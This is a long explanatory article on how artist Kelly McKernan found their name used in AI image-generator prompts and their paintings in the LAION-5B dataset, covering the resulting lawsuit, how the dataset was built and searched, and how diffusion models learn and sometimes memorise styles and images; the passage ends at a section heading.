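# How Kelly McKernan found their art and name in AI training data and prompts

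## What Kelly McKernan noticed in 2022

Kelly McKernan is a painter and illustrator who lives in Nashville, Tennessee. In 2022 McKernan, who uses the pronoun they, learned that strangers were typing McKernan's name into image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion to get pictures in the artist's style. McKernan then found their own paintings in LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion captioned image links that developers used to train such programs. McKernan complained publicly, and in January 2023 joined two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz, in suing Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. The case, Andersen v. Stability AI, has not come to trial. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the next large hearing will be on 29 September 2027.

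### McKernan's work before the image generators

McKernan paints in watercolour and acrylic gouache, an opaque water-based paint, and takes inspiration from Art Nouveau, a decorative movement from about a century ago. They described their work in an episode of the podcast *Click Here* that MIT CSAIL Alliances, an industry programme, rebroadcast in 2024. Most of the paintings show women woven into dense patterns, and McKernan thinks of most as self-portraits, even when the face is someone else's.

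McKernan is a working freelancer. The gallery Modern Eden lists a fine arts degree from Kennesaw State University and exhibitions since 2009. Creative Bloq's *Kelly McKernan*, a contributor's profile, mentions that they travel to conventions and mentor students through Patreon, where followers pay artists by subscription. The notes to The Dark Art Society Podcast's *Kelly McKernan* mention a comic book for the rock band Evanescence. Much of the steady money came from smaller jobs. McKernan told TIME that they used to get several commissions a month, for book covers from self-publishing authors and album art from Nashville musicians. Such buyers have small budgets and may settle for a roughly right picture, which helps explain why McKernan took the imitations so seriously.

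McKernan had also been posting pictures online since 2002, when they joined DeviantArt in high school to meet other artists, according to Ta's report for the radio station KCRW, *Artist takes legal action alleging AI copies their creative style*. McKernan kept posting there for the next two decades. They told Woods and Ma (2023), in *AI-generated images breach copyright law, artists say*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, that they made no money from it at the start and wanted feedback and company. So by 2022, anyone could find a large body of McKernan's work on the open web with the artist's name beside it.

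### Image generators, prompts and training data

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In *MARK’S MIDJOURNEY (1)*, Frauenfelder (2022), an early user, describes asking Midjourney for illustrations from a 1960s children's book about warlocks. Within a minute, it produced four different pictures. He could then change the wording and try again, or ask for variations on a picture he liked. The first image generators took only text, but later versions also accepted pictures, with or without text.

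Developers train such a system on a very large collection of captioned images, called the training data, instead of programming it with rules for drawing a warlock. The program learns from this data how words relate to the look of pictures. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the November version of the artists' lawsuit, puts the number of image and caption pairs used to train the programs in the case in the billions. A prompt can include an artist's name as well as a word like "warlock", and the name changes the picture if the program has learned to connect it with a certain look.

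Both programs in McKernan's story reached the public in the summer of 2022. AMT Lab's *A Midjourney Review* dates Midjourney to July, although the website HILOBROW, introducing Frauenfelder's pictures on 29 July, still described it as being in closed beta, a test version for a limited group of users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. How people used each program affects what anyone can know about the use of McKernan's name. Midjourney's users typed their prompts into Discord, a chat service, many of them in public channels where everyone else could read the prompts and see the results. Stable Diffusion was a free download, and people who ran it on their own computers left no public record of their prompts.

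### The tagged posts

McKernan was curious about the new programs at first, according to Woods and Ma. Then people on Twitter and Instagram began tagging McKernan in posts. In the *Click Here* episode, McKernan recalls following one of these tags to a page of pictures under their name, none of which McKernan had painted. McKernan looked into how their name had got there and found that users were putting it in prompts.

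McKernan told Ta that the people tagging them were "not necessarily giving me credit", only using the name as a prompt. But the tags were how McKernan found out. If users didn't mention that they had typed the name, McKernan had no sign of it, so the posts they saw can only have been part of what people were making.

No interview gives an exact date for the first tag. *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’* (Noveck and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from the end of August 2023, puts the beginning about a year earlier, which would be around August 2022 and within weeks of the two releases. The order of events (tags first, then the prompts, then the training data) comes from interviews McKernan gave months or years afterwards. The accounts agree reasonably well, but McKernan is the source for all of them.

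The accounts agree less on how closely the pictures resembled McKernan's paintings. On *Click Here* McKernan said of the first ones, "Didn't look like my work, but it was using my name." Noveck and O'Brien call the images eerily similar to McKernan's style, and McKernan told Woods and Ma, "I can see my hand in, but it's not my work." To TIME, McKernan compared the pictures to unfinished sketches in their head that they had not yet put on paper. Both kinds of statement may well be true, because different users wrote different prompts for different programs, and an artist will see differences from their own work that a stranger misses. The comparison with unfinished sketches also suggests that McKernan mostly recognised something closer to a picture they might have painted next than to a copy of a particular painting. This matters for the legal argument because copyright protects a particular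 picture but not a style.

McKernan has said consistently for years that the images left them feeling violated and disturbed, and for a time put them off painting altogether. They later made a painting on the subject, "Artifact", for a show at Gallery 1988. Gizmodo quotes an admirer who had wanted McKernan in the show from the start and who saw in the painting the artist's own work "taken and mutated into something else".

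McKernan first responded by writing to people directly. They told Noveck and O'Brien that when users tagged them on Twitter, they replied that they were uncomfortable and had not agreed to this use of their name or work. McKernan said they also wrote to some of the companies, introducing themselves as a "little artist" and asking the companies not to use their work in this way, but none replied. Noveck and O'Brien do not name the companies, and McKernan's word is the only evidence for the messages to them.

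One of the companies was DeviantArt, where McKernan had posted pictures for twenty years without pay. Woods and Ma report that McKernan was livid when the site began offering its own image generator for a monthly fee. The generator was built on Stable Diffusion, and according to the complaint, that model's training data included many pictures from DeviantArt members. The site was now selling access to a program that could imitate its members, and it gave them no share of the money. McKernan wrote about this on social media, where a December 2022 post spread widely and led to the invitation to join the lawsuit.

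### How often people used the name

Two similar figures for the use of McKernan's name have circulated since 2023, but one counts uses in prompts and the other counts images. Woods and Ma reported for NPR in February 2023 that people had typed "in the style of Kelly McKernan" into image generators over 12,000 times. Later that year, TIME reported evidence on the Midjourney Discord server of more than 11,000 images in McKernan's style.

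One prompt usually produces several pictures. At the rate Frauenfelder described, four pictures per prompt, 12,000 prompts would yield 48,000 pictures, not counting variations. The other report gives 11,000 pictures, so the two differ by a factor of about four if both are taken literally.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and Ma | over 12,000 | uses of the name in prompts | image generators, none named |
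| TIME | more than 11,000 | images in McKernan's style | Midjourney's Discord server |

More likely, both numbers come from similar searches, and one of the reports used a loose word for the results. Midjourney's bot on Discord posted its four pictures in a single message with the text of the prompt. If the user then asked for a variation or an enlargement, the bot posted a new message with the same text. Someone who searched the server for "Kelly McKernan" would therefore have counted messages, and there were more of those than prompts people wrote but fewer than pictures they received. This would also explain why the later figure is smaller, even though the total should only have grown. But this is a guess, because neither report explains who did the counting or how.

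Counts of prompts are easily confused with counts of images. *Artists Against AI*, Quinn's article on a law review's website, cites the NPR report for its figure but gives it as over 12,000 images with McKernan's name attached. Readers of the article can't tell that the figure was originally a count of prompts.

Even a careful count of prompts would not show how many people used McKernan's name, because one enthusiast can send the same name dozens of times in an evening. Many prompts also name several artists, so McKernan's share in the result could be large or very small. And a search of Discord misses everything that people made with Stable Diffusion on their own machines. The figures are best read as a sign of scale, showing thousands of uses within months of the programs' release for an artist who was not very famous outside their field.

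Some artists' names were used far more than McKernan's. *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images*, a study by the video-editing software company Kapwing, ranks the Art Nouveau poster designer Alphonse Mucha first among artists, with 230,794 Midjourney prompts. That is about nineteen times the NPR figure for McKernan. The comparison is rough, because Kapwing's count includes videos, which Midjourney did not make in 2022, and so must run to a later date, but the gap is large. McKernan was also living on commissions that imitations could take away, while Mucha died in 1939.

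### The search result, the print shops and the missing commissions

The imitations later appeared in web search results, where people who had never used an image generator could see them. In the November 2023 complaint, the plaintiffs say that McKernan had recently searched the web for their own name, and that the top result was a picture someone had made with Midjourney by using that name in the prompt. McKernan told the same story on *Click Here*, saying they had searched Google for their name plus "artwork". "My name has just been taken out of my own control," they said.

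This episode is better supported than most of the others because the complaint gives the address of the page. The page is a blog post whose address contains the date 11 December 2022 and the words "image in the style of Kelly McKernan". So the picture had been online for almost a year when the complaint described it as the top result. The full name in the title probably helped it rank highly. The ranking is harder to confirm afterwards, since search results change over time and differ between users. An author who has heard of McKernan and looks them up to commission a cover may judge them by a picture they did not paint.

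McKernan also told Ta that people were selling the imitations by uploading generated pictures to Redbubble and other print-on-demand sites, which print a design on a poster or shirt once a customer orders it. McKernan said the sellers put McKernan's name in the listing descriptions, where shoppers searching for the artist would find it, and were making "a steady living" from the sales. Ta does not identify any seller or listing, so the claim rests on McKernan's word. It is plausible that such listings existed, and McKernan was in a position to see them, but a marketplace does not show outsiders what sellers earn.

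TIME reports that McKernan's commissions dried up as image generators became popular. McKernan said on *Click Here* that they usually made about $32,000 a year, but made about $22,000 in the year they were describing, nearly a third less. They had taken a second job teaching illustration to make up the difference. There is no particular reason to doubt these figures, but the cause of the drop is less certain. Clients don't tell an artist when they type the artist's name into Midjourney, and a freelancer's income can fall for many reasons, such as a poor year for self-published books or time spent on a lawsuit. McKernan's explanation fits the timing, but none of the interviews identifies a client who used an image generator instead of hiring them.

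## How the paintings got into LAION-5B and how an artist can check

It is much easier to trace how a painting got into the training data than to tie a lost commission to an image generator. LAION, the Hamburg nonprofit behind LAION-5B, published its method along with the dataset. The artists' lawyers also attached nine of McKernan's entries to the November 2023 complaint, with the caption and web address of each. One is for a painting called "Lady of Light", which was on DeviantArt under McKernan's username.

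### From a web page to LAION's servers

The process began with Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the public web since 2008. It copies web pages automatically and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the dataset, put a recent snapshot at around 3 billion pages. At some point Common Crawl copied a page that displayed "Lady of Light".

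The code of a web page holds the address of each picture and often a short description, called alt-text. Screen readers read this text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pictures. LAION's software went through Common Crawl's files, picked out the pictures that had alt-text, and used that text as their captions. The caption for this painting was "Lady of Light by kellymckernan". McKernan's two other DeviantArt entries also combine title and username, as do two by another plaintiff, Grzegorz Rutkowski. DeviantArt probably generated these captions automatically, in which case the titles McKernan gave the paintings became part of their labels for AI training.

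LAION then downloaded the pictures using about 300 small rented computers at a time, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, as well as very large files and repeated addresses. "Lady of Light" passed these filters, although the copy was only 314 pixels wide and 400 high.

Most of McKernan's nine entries came from other websites:

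| Where the picture was | Entries | Example of a caption |
|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt | 3 | "Lady of Light by kellymckernan" |
| Pinterest | 2 | "Concede", by Kelly McKernan |
| Ego-AlterEgo, a blog | 2 | "Kelly McKernan, paintings" |
| Every Day Original, an art site | 1 | "kelly mckernan art" |
| A Google image server | 1 | "Femme of Fantasy Come Alive in Kelly McKernan's Paintings" |

McKernan's paintings could have ended up in LAION-5B even if the artist had never used DeviantArt, because other people had shared them with the artist's name beside them.

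### How LAION scored the captions

A lot of alt-text, such as file names and strings of search keywords, is useless as a caption. To test automatically whether a text fitted its picture, LAION used CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected these pairs by looking for texts that matched roughly 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP learned from them to turn any picture or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists.

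LAION compared the two lists using cosine similarity. This calculation multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by each list's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a better match.

CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding of a picture is (2, 3, 6). Its length is the square root of 4 + 9 + 36, which is 7. Here are two possible captions, with invented embeddings that both have length 3:

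| Caption | Embedding | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lady of Light by kellymckernan" | (1, −2, 2) | 2 − 6 + 12 = 8 | 8 ÷ (7 × 3) = 0.38 |
| "click to enlarge" | (2, 2, −1) | 4 + 6 − 6 = 4 | 4 ÷ (7 × 3) = 0.19 |

LAION's cut-off was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others, so it would have kept the first pair and dropped the second. Beaumont (2022) explains in *LAION-5B*, LAION's announcement of the dataset, that people chose these values after inspecting test results. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs and left 5.85 billion, though a cut-off of 0.28 may look lenient on a scale that goes up to 1.

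The complaint doesn't give the scores of McKernan's paintings, but each must have reached the cut-off to be on the list. The score measures only how well the text and picture match, so the artist's consent and the ownership of the copyright didn't affect it.

### A list of links

LAION-5B is a very long table with a row for each pair of picture and caption. Each row contains the picture's address rather than the picture itself, along with the caption, the dimensions, the similarity score, and estimates of whether the picture has a watermark or is unsafe to view. LAION let anyone reuse the table, but Beaumont noted that "the images are under their copyright."

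Anyone who wants to train a model on LAION-5B has to download the pictures first. LAION offered a free program, img2dataset, for this. One computer could fetch 100 million pictures in 20 hours, and ten could fetch the whole dataset in about a week.

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm argues in the complaint that everyone who trained a model on LAION-5B must have copied the plaintiffs' pictures. This is mostly right, but some links in the dataset stop working, and a developer may use only some of them. Deleting a painting from the web doesn't remove the copies that developers have already made.

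LAION must have made copies too, since its software couldn't score a picture without downloading it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, describes how the makers of such datasets try to download every picture, keep the pairs whose pictures download successfully, and then run CLIP.

LAION announced LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. The complaint gives the release date as October 2022, which is the date of the paper. If the October date were right, Stable Diffusion, released in August, would predate the data its developers used to train it.

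Both the announcement and the paper recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it in finished products. Part of McKernan's criticism, in Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives*, is that companies made money from a dataset that LAION had created for nonprofit use. But one of those companies, Stability AI, had helped LAION produce the dataset. LAION's announcement thanks it, among others, for computing resources. The complaint also quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, as writing in August 2022 that he had funded LAION, and as denying it after the artists sued.

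### Searching by name or by picture

No artist can read through billions of rows, so checking depends on a search tool. LAION offered one from the start, a website called clip-retrieval. The artist Holly Herndon announced another, Have I Been Trained, on 14 September 2022, only a few weeks after strangers had begun tagging McKernan in imitations. DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating AI* reproduces her post. Input credits the tool to Spawning, an organisation that Herndon and the artist Mat Dryhurst set up with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the founders of a software studio.

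Users can search both sites by entering words or uploading a picture. The software uses CLIP to turn the query into an embedding, then looks for the pictures in the dataset with the most similar embeddings. A search for "Kelly McKernan" therefore brings up pictures whose embeddings are close to the name's, and it may miss a painting even if the name is in the caption. Uploading a picture is the better way to check a single painting, because an identical copy will have almost exactly the same embedding.

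The complaint demonstrates this with "Serf and Greyhounds", a drawing by Karla Ortiz. A search on clip-retrieval found it with the exact caption from Ortiz's website and the address of the image file there. Some people also found pictures they had never put online. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* recounts how a woman who posts as Lapine found a photograph that a doctor took in 2013 for her medical file. She had agreed to its use only in that file.

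LAION compressed 9 terabytes of embeddings into an 800-gigabyte index, which makes searching billions of pictures faster but less exact. According to the complaint, neither site is certain to find every work by an artist. The search also returns the nearest pictures it can find even when the right one isn't there, so artists have to look through the results and recognise their own work.

### How many of McKernan's works are in the dataset

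The plaintiffs confirmed their entries by searching for their own names on both sites. They present the pictures in the complaint as a sample, so McKernan's total is at least nine.

McKernan's own figures are higher but inconsistent. McKernan told Ta that the data included "over 50 artworks of mine". In the *Click Here* episode from MIT CSAIL Alliances, they said "more than 50% of my paintings", and later "50 or so paintings". "50%" was probably a slip for "50", because the two figures would match only if McKernan had made about a hundred paintings, which seems low for someone who described the work at stake to Ta as 15 years of art. The episode has other mistakes, such as its host calling LAION-5B a company in Sweden.

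About fifty is therefore the more believable figure, although McKernan has not published a list. It may be a count of search results, which could include the same painting more than once. LAION removed duplicates only when they had the same web address, so a picture on two websites could appear in the dataset twice. Ortiz's "Serf and Greyhounds" is listed once from Ortiz's website and once from an art blog.

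None of the interviews gives a date for McKernan's first search. If McKernan used Have I Been Trained, the search can't have been before mid-September 2022. They could have searched earlier on clip-retrieval, but far fewer artists knew about that site.

### What a hit proves

If a painting is listed in LAION-5B, LAION's software found it at the listed address and its caption passed the CLIP test. A particular model could have learned from the painting, but the listing doesn't prove that it did.

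The evidence is strongest for Stable Diffusion. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues list the parts of the dataset that Stable Diffusion's developers used: the 2.32 billion pairs with English captions, a set of 170 million high-resolution pictures, and a set of 120 million pictures that a program had rated as attractive. The plaintiffs assume in their complaint that all their pictures were in the English part because the captions are in English. This is very likely for a full sentence like "Femme of Fantasy Come Alive in Kelly McKernan's Paintings". It is less certain for "Sakura by kellymckernan", because LAION's language detector often put short texts with names into a separate group with no clear language. The small copy of "Lady of Light" was probably not in the high-resolution set. Still, with at least nine entries and perhaps fifty, it would be surprising if none of McKernan's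 paintings were used to train Stable Diffusion.

Much less is known about Midjourney's training data. Input describes LAION-5B as training data for both programs, and the plaintiffs allege the same, but Midjourney has not published a comparable account of what it used. A search result on Have I Been Trained is therefore weaker evidence against Midjourney, even though most of the imitations McKernan could see were made with it.

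### Opt-out and opt-in

Have I Been Trained also let artists register a preference to opt in or out of AI training. McKernan doesn't think an opt-out is good enough, because developers should have asked artists first. "The default should have been opt-in," they told Creative Bloq. They also pointed out that many artists can't opt out because they don't know they are in a dataset.

McKernan's experience supports this. They only started looking because strangers had tagged them. Spawning also opened its register after people had downloaded Stable Diffusion, and no opt-out could remove a painting's influence from that model. At best, the register could affect later models, and only if their developers chose to consult it. An artist with copies on Pinterest and several blogs would also need the opt-out to cover pictures on sites they don't control.

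The case for opt-out is mainly practical. LAION-5B has links to millions of domains, and nobody could have asked all the owners, so an opt-in rule would have meant a much smaller dataset. But this argument only covers the burden on developers. An opt-out shifts that burden to artists, who have to find and report their own pictures.

### The dataset since December 2023

LAION withdrew its datasets three weeks after the plaintiffs filed the November complaint, but it did so because researchers had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported the finding on 20 December 2023. LAION had taken the datasets down the day before, saying it was acting "in an abundance of caution" (Fortune, 2023).

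LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. 404 Media reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from child protection organisations. That is about one link in 2.6 million, and there is no reason to think any of them led to McKernan's paintings. Withdrawing the original dataset didn't affect models that developers had already trained or copies that people had already downloaded.

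It is unclear whether Have I Been Trained still offers a working search of LAION data in late 2026. If it doesn't, an artist can ask someone with a copy of the dataset to search the captions for their name. This would find some entries that a CLIP search misses, but not those whose captions leave out the name.

The stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg, Germany, for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. The regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because German copyright law allows automated analysis of works for scientific research, and the higher regional court rejected his appeal in December 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) announced that day. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date. A ruling against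 LAION would mean that its download of a picture like "Lady of Light" may have been unlawful in Germany. It would not settle whether American companies could train their models on the painting, which the court in California must decide.

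## Why typing an artist's name changes the picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. The prompt, including any name in it, affects every step. When someone types McKernan's name, the program doesn't look up any of the paintings.

### Learning to predict noise

Training uses captioned pictures such as "Lady of Light". The software turns a picture into a list of numbers and adds random noise, and the model estimates what that noise was. The training loss measures how wrong the estimate is. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the loss for a model without captions. With a caption, it becomes:

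L = ‖ ε − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, t, c) ‖²

- L is the loss.
- x is the picture, as a list of numbers.
- ε is the noise, a list of random numbers of the same length.
- t is the step, which sets how much noise the software adds.
- aₜ is a number that falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise) as t rises.
- c is the embedding of the caption.
- f is the model, whose output is its estimate of ε.
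- ‖ ‖² means squaring every number in the list and adding up the squares.

Suppose a picture consists of a single number, 0.5, the noise is 1, and aₜ is 0.64. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy picture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the model estimates the noise at 0.7, it is off by 0.3, and the loss is 0.09. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. It repeats this with many pictures and noise levels.

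The model learns from captions because they improve its estimates. When noise hides most of a painting, the words "Kelly McKernan" are still a clue that it probably shows a woman surrounded by dense patterns. Using the clue lowers the model's prediction error, so training strengthens the link between the name and the look.

Stable Diffusion does all this with a compressed version of each picture, which saves a lot of computing. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind this design, also added cross-attention layers, which let text influence the picture.

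### How the prompt steers each step

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The model estimates the noise as if it covered a picture that fits the prompt. The program removes part of the estimated noise, then repeats the process on the result.

Developers usually strengthen the effect of the prompt with a method called classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes how to train a single model both with and without captions. The model can then make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with a blank in its place. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) gives the formula that Stable Diffusion uses to combine them, which is equivalent to:

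ê = f(z, t, ∅) + s · ( f(z, t, c) − f(z, t, ∅) )

Here ê is the final estimate of the noise, z is the unfinished picture, ∅ is the blank, and s is the guidance scale. c is now the embedding of the prompt, and the other symbols are the same as before. If s is 0, the prompt has no effect. If s is above 1, the program exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as shifting away from the unguided result.

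The table shows how this changes the effect of an artist's name, using a guidance scale of 7 and invented estimates for a single number in the picture.

| Prompt | Model's estimate | Estimate after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| blank | 0.20 | – |
| "chef" | 0.26 | 0.20 + 7 × 0.06 = 0.62 |
| "kelly mckernan chef" | 0.29 | 0.20 + 7 × 0.09 = 0.83 |

Adding the name changed the model's estimate by only 0.03, but guidance multiplied that difference by seven, to 0.21. The program applies guidance at every step, so even a weak link between a name and a look can visibly affect the picture.

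### Fifty paintings among two billion

If Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on 2 billion pictures and 50 were McKernan's, the artist's share was one in 40 million. Nasr and colleagues put the training data at 160 million pictures, probably because they counted a smaller selection that the developers used later in training. Even if that selection included all 50 of McKernan's pictures, they would make up one in 3.2 million.

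The effect of typing McKernan's name depends more on what the pictures with "Kelly McKernan" in their captions have in common than on McKernan's share of all the pictures. If there were 60 of these and 50 showed McKernan's paintings, the relevant share would be 83%. A rare name with a consistent body of work behind it is a much more specific instruction than a word like "woman", which appears in captions for photographs, cartoons and advertisements and so doesn't point to any one style.

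The model also didn't have to learn everything about McKernan's style from McKernan's own work. Its training data included plenty of watercolours, Art Nouveau posters and portraits of women, so it only had to link the name to a combination of things it could already draw. That makes it hard to tell how much of an imitation comes from the 50 paintings. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without them, but Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars.

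### What the text encoder already knew

A separate part of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder, turns the prompt into an embedding. Its developers trained it before the rest of the model, and the training data differed between versions:

| Stable Diffusion version | Text encoder | Training data of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenAI's own 400 million pairs |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP, LAION's version of CLIP | English part of LAION-5B |
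| XL 1.0 | one of each | both |

OpenAI never published the image-caption pairs it used to train the text encoder, so nobody outside the company can check whether they included McKernan's paintings. If they did, the encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion may already have placed "Kelly McKernan" close to "Art Nouveau" before the rest of the model was trained on LAION pictures. A good imitation from version 1.5 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the style from LAION-5B.

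The link to LAION is more direct for version 2.0. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm argues in the complaint that LAION must have used the plaintiffs' pictures to train OpenCLIP. That is likely true of most of McKernan's pictures.

### The "chef" and "teacher" tests

In November 2023 the plaintiffs tested how their names affected the output of the products they were suing over. They entered "chef", then "kelly mckernan chef", and did the same with "teacher" and with other artists' names. These plain subjects were a sensible choice because neither word implies Art Nouveau.

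They tested McKernan's name in Runway's AI Magic Tools, which they believed ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in Midjourney 5.2, with a setting that turned off Midjourney's house style. In the complaint, they say that adding McKernan's name produced colourful, female-presenting faces with elaborate hair and decorations in both products and for both subjects. Sarah Andersen's name turned chefs and teachers into variations on the main character of her comic, and Gerald Brom's added skulls.

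The plaintiffs conclude that any difference must be due to the artist's name. A single pair of pictures doesn't establish this, because a diffusion model starts with different noise each time and produces different pictures even from the same prompt. The same features also appeared with two subjects and in two companies' products, which is more convincing. Still, the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the examples and wrote the descriptions, and they don't report how many pictures they made in total.

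They also left out an important comparison with a name that doesn't belong to an artist. Kelly is often a woman's name, so "kelly smith chef" might produce female faces too, but it would be less likely to produce the elaborate hair. The plaintiffs ran into a similar problem with the photographer Jingna Zhang. Prompts with her name produced Asian chefs, and the plaintiffs acknowledge that her subjects' ethnicity is incidental to her work.

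### Measuring imitation

In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.5 could imitate 70 living artists who published or sold work online and had more than 100 pictures in LAION's data. They prompted the model with "Artwork from" followed by each artist's name, then used CLIP to match the resulting picture to one of 73 labels: the 70 artists' names and three general labels, such as "Digital Artwork".

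Over ten rounds, CLIP picked the right artist for 81.0% of the pictures, compared with 1.4% expected from guessing. The result was almost the same, 81.2%, for the 250 artists with the most pictures in the data. With 70 randomly generated names, CLIP matched only six pictures, or 8.6%, to the right name, so most of the effect depends on what the models have learned about particular artists.

The weakness of this test is that it used CLIP to assess the imitations, and CLIP also supplied Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder. CLIP could recognise features it associates with a name even if a person would see no resemblance. Casper and colleagues therefore also compared the imitations with a real picture by each artist, taken from the top result of a Google image search. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others.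 But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, 16 of 70 still passed, presumably because many digital artists paint similar things. This second test also relied on CLIP to measure how close the pictures were.

A later study, *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), compared how well 30 volunteers and computer models matched pictures by style. The artists it analysed included the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski.

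McKernan may not have qualified for the 2023 study, since about fifty pictures would fall short of its minimum. The study's results make it very plausible that McKernan's name worked in Stable Diffusion prompts, but they don't show how well.

### Reproducing a particular picture

Imitating McKernan's style means making a new picture that looks like their work, while reproducing "Lady of Light" would mean making the same painting again. Nasr and colleagues looked for reproductions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different results, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had memorised a picture.

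They then compared the suspected copies with the training pictures, number by number, and found 94 copies. After also checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye, they report a total of 109, although they say the visual check added 13, which would make 107. The reported total is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried, even though they had chosen the ones most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

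In one case, the name "Ann Graham Lotz" alone produced a nearly identical copy of the portrait photograph on her Wikipedia page. A name can therefore produce a copy if it appears mostly with one picture in the training data. McKernan's name appeared with many different paintings, so it is more likely to produce a mixture of their common features. None of the nine entries in the complaint suggests that a McKernan painting had anywhere near 100 duplicates.

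But a model can still copy a painting that has few duplicates in its training data. Nasr and colleagues found no copies when they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, but Google's larger model Imagen reproduced three of 500 such pictures, each of which appeared only once. Their strict definition of a copy excluded a recognisable new picture of Barack Obama, and it would also exclude a loose repainting of "Lady of Light".

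Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney version 4. Some were what he calls template verbatims, which keep most of the original image but change parts of it. These are harder to detect, and they still appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

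More recent work supports the main conclusions of these early studies. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, reports a clear link between duplication and successful extraction, and lists removing duplicates as a partial remedy. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training data. Diffusion models can memorise pictures, but the evidence is strongest for pictures with many duplicates, and researchers often needed to know what they were looking for. There is much broader evidence that using an artist's name in a prompt produces imitations.

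### Stored copies or general features

The plaintiffs treat both kinds of result as signs that a diffusion model stores compressed copies of its training pictures and blends them to make new ones, as they argue in the complaint. Their best quotation comes from Stability AI's Emad Mostaque, who said in September 2022 that his company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those".

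Taken literally, this can't be true. Mostaque elsewhere put the number of pictures at 2 billion, which leaves one byte per picture in a two-gigabyte file. A byte can hold only one of 256 values, while the original pictures averaged 50,000 bytes each. Most of what the model learned must therefore be shared between many pictures. During training, every picture adjusts the same set of weights. The method doesn't save a separate sequence of steps for each picture, as the plaintiffs say it does.

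But the file could still contain some copies despite this average. At 50,000 bytes each, the 109 pictures that Nasr and colleagues found would take up less than 6 megabytes, a tiny part of the file. The researchers left open whether large models produce something new or "copy and interpolate" between training pictures. The reply that models learn general features is thus right about most pictures, but a model may still have memorised a particular one.

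The "chef" pictures fit the general-features explanation better because they show McKernan's colours and decorations on a subject that Runway's and Midjourney's models would have had to learn mostly from other people's pictures. Casper and colleagues' result doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a model could pass their test without being able to reproduce a single painting.

The plaintiffs' other argument uses image prompts. They gave Stability AI's Reimagine XL, Runway's Image Variation tool and Midjourney pictures from the dataset, including some of McKernan's, and got back pictures they call substantially similar. Stability AI said that Reimagine XL didn't use a single pixel of the original, only an embedding of it. The plaintiffs infer that the details must have come from stored copies.

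However, the embedding itself describes the picture, and may be enough for a model to make something similar. A simple test would be to use a painting that McKernan finished after the model was trained, but the plaintiffs don't report one. If the variations were just as close to the original, stored copies wouldn't be needed to explain them, whereas clearly less similar variations would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger.

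### How names became style words

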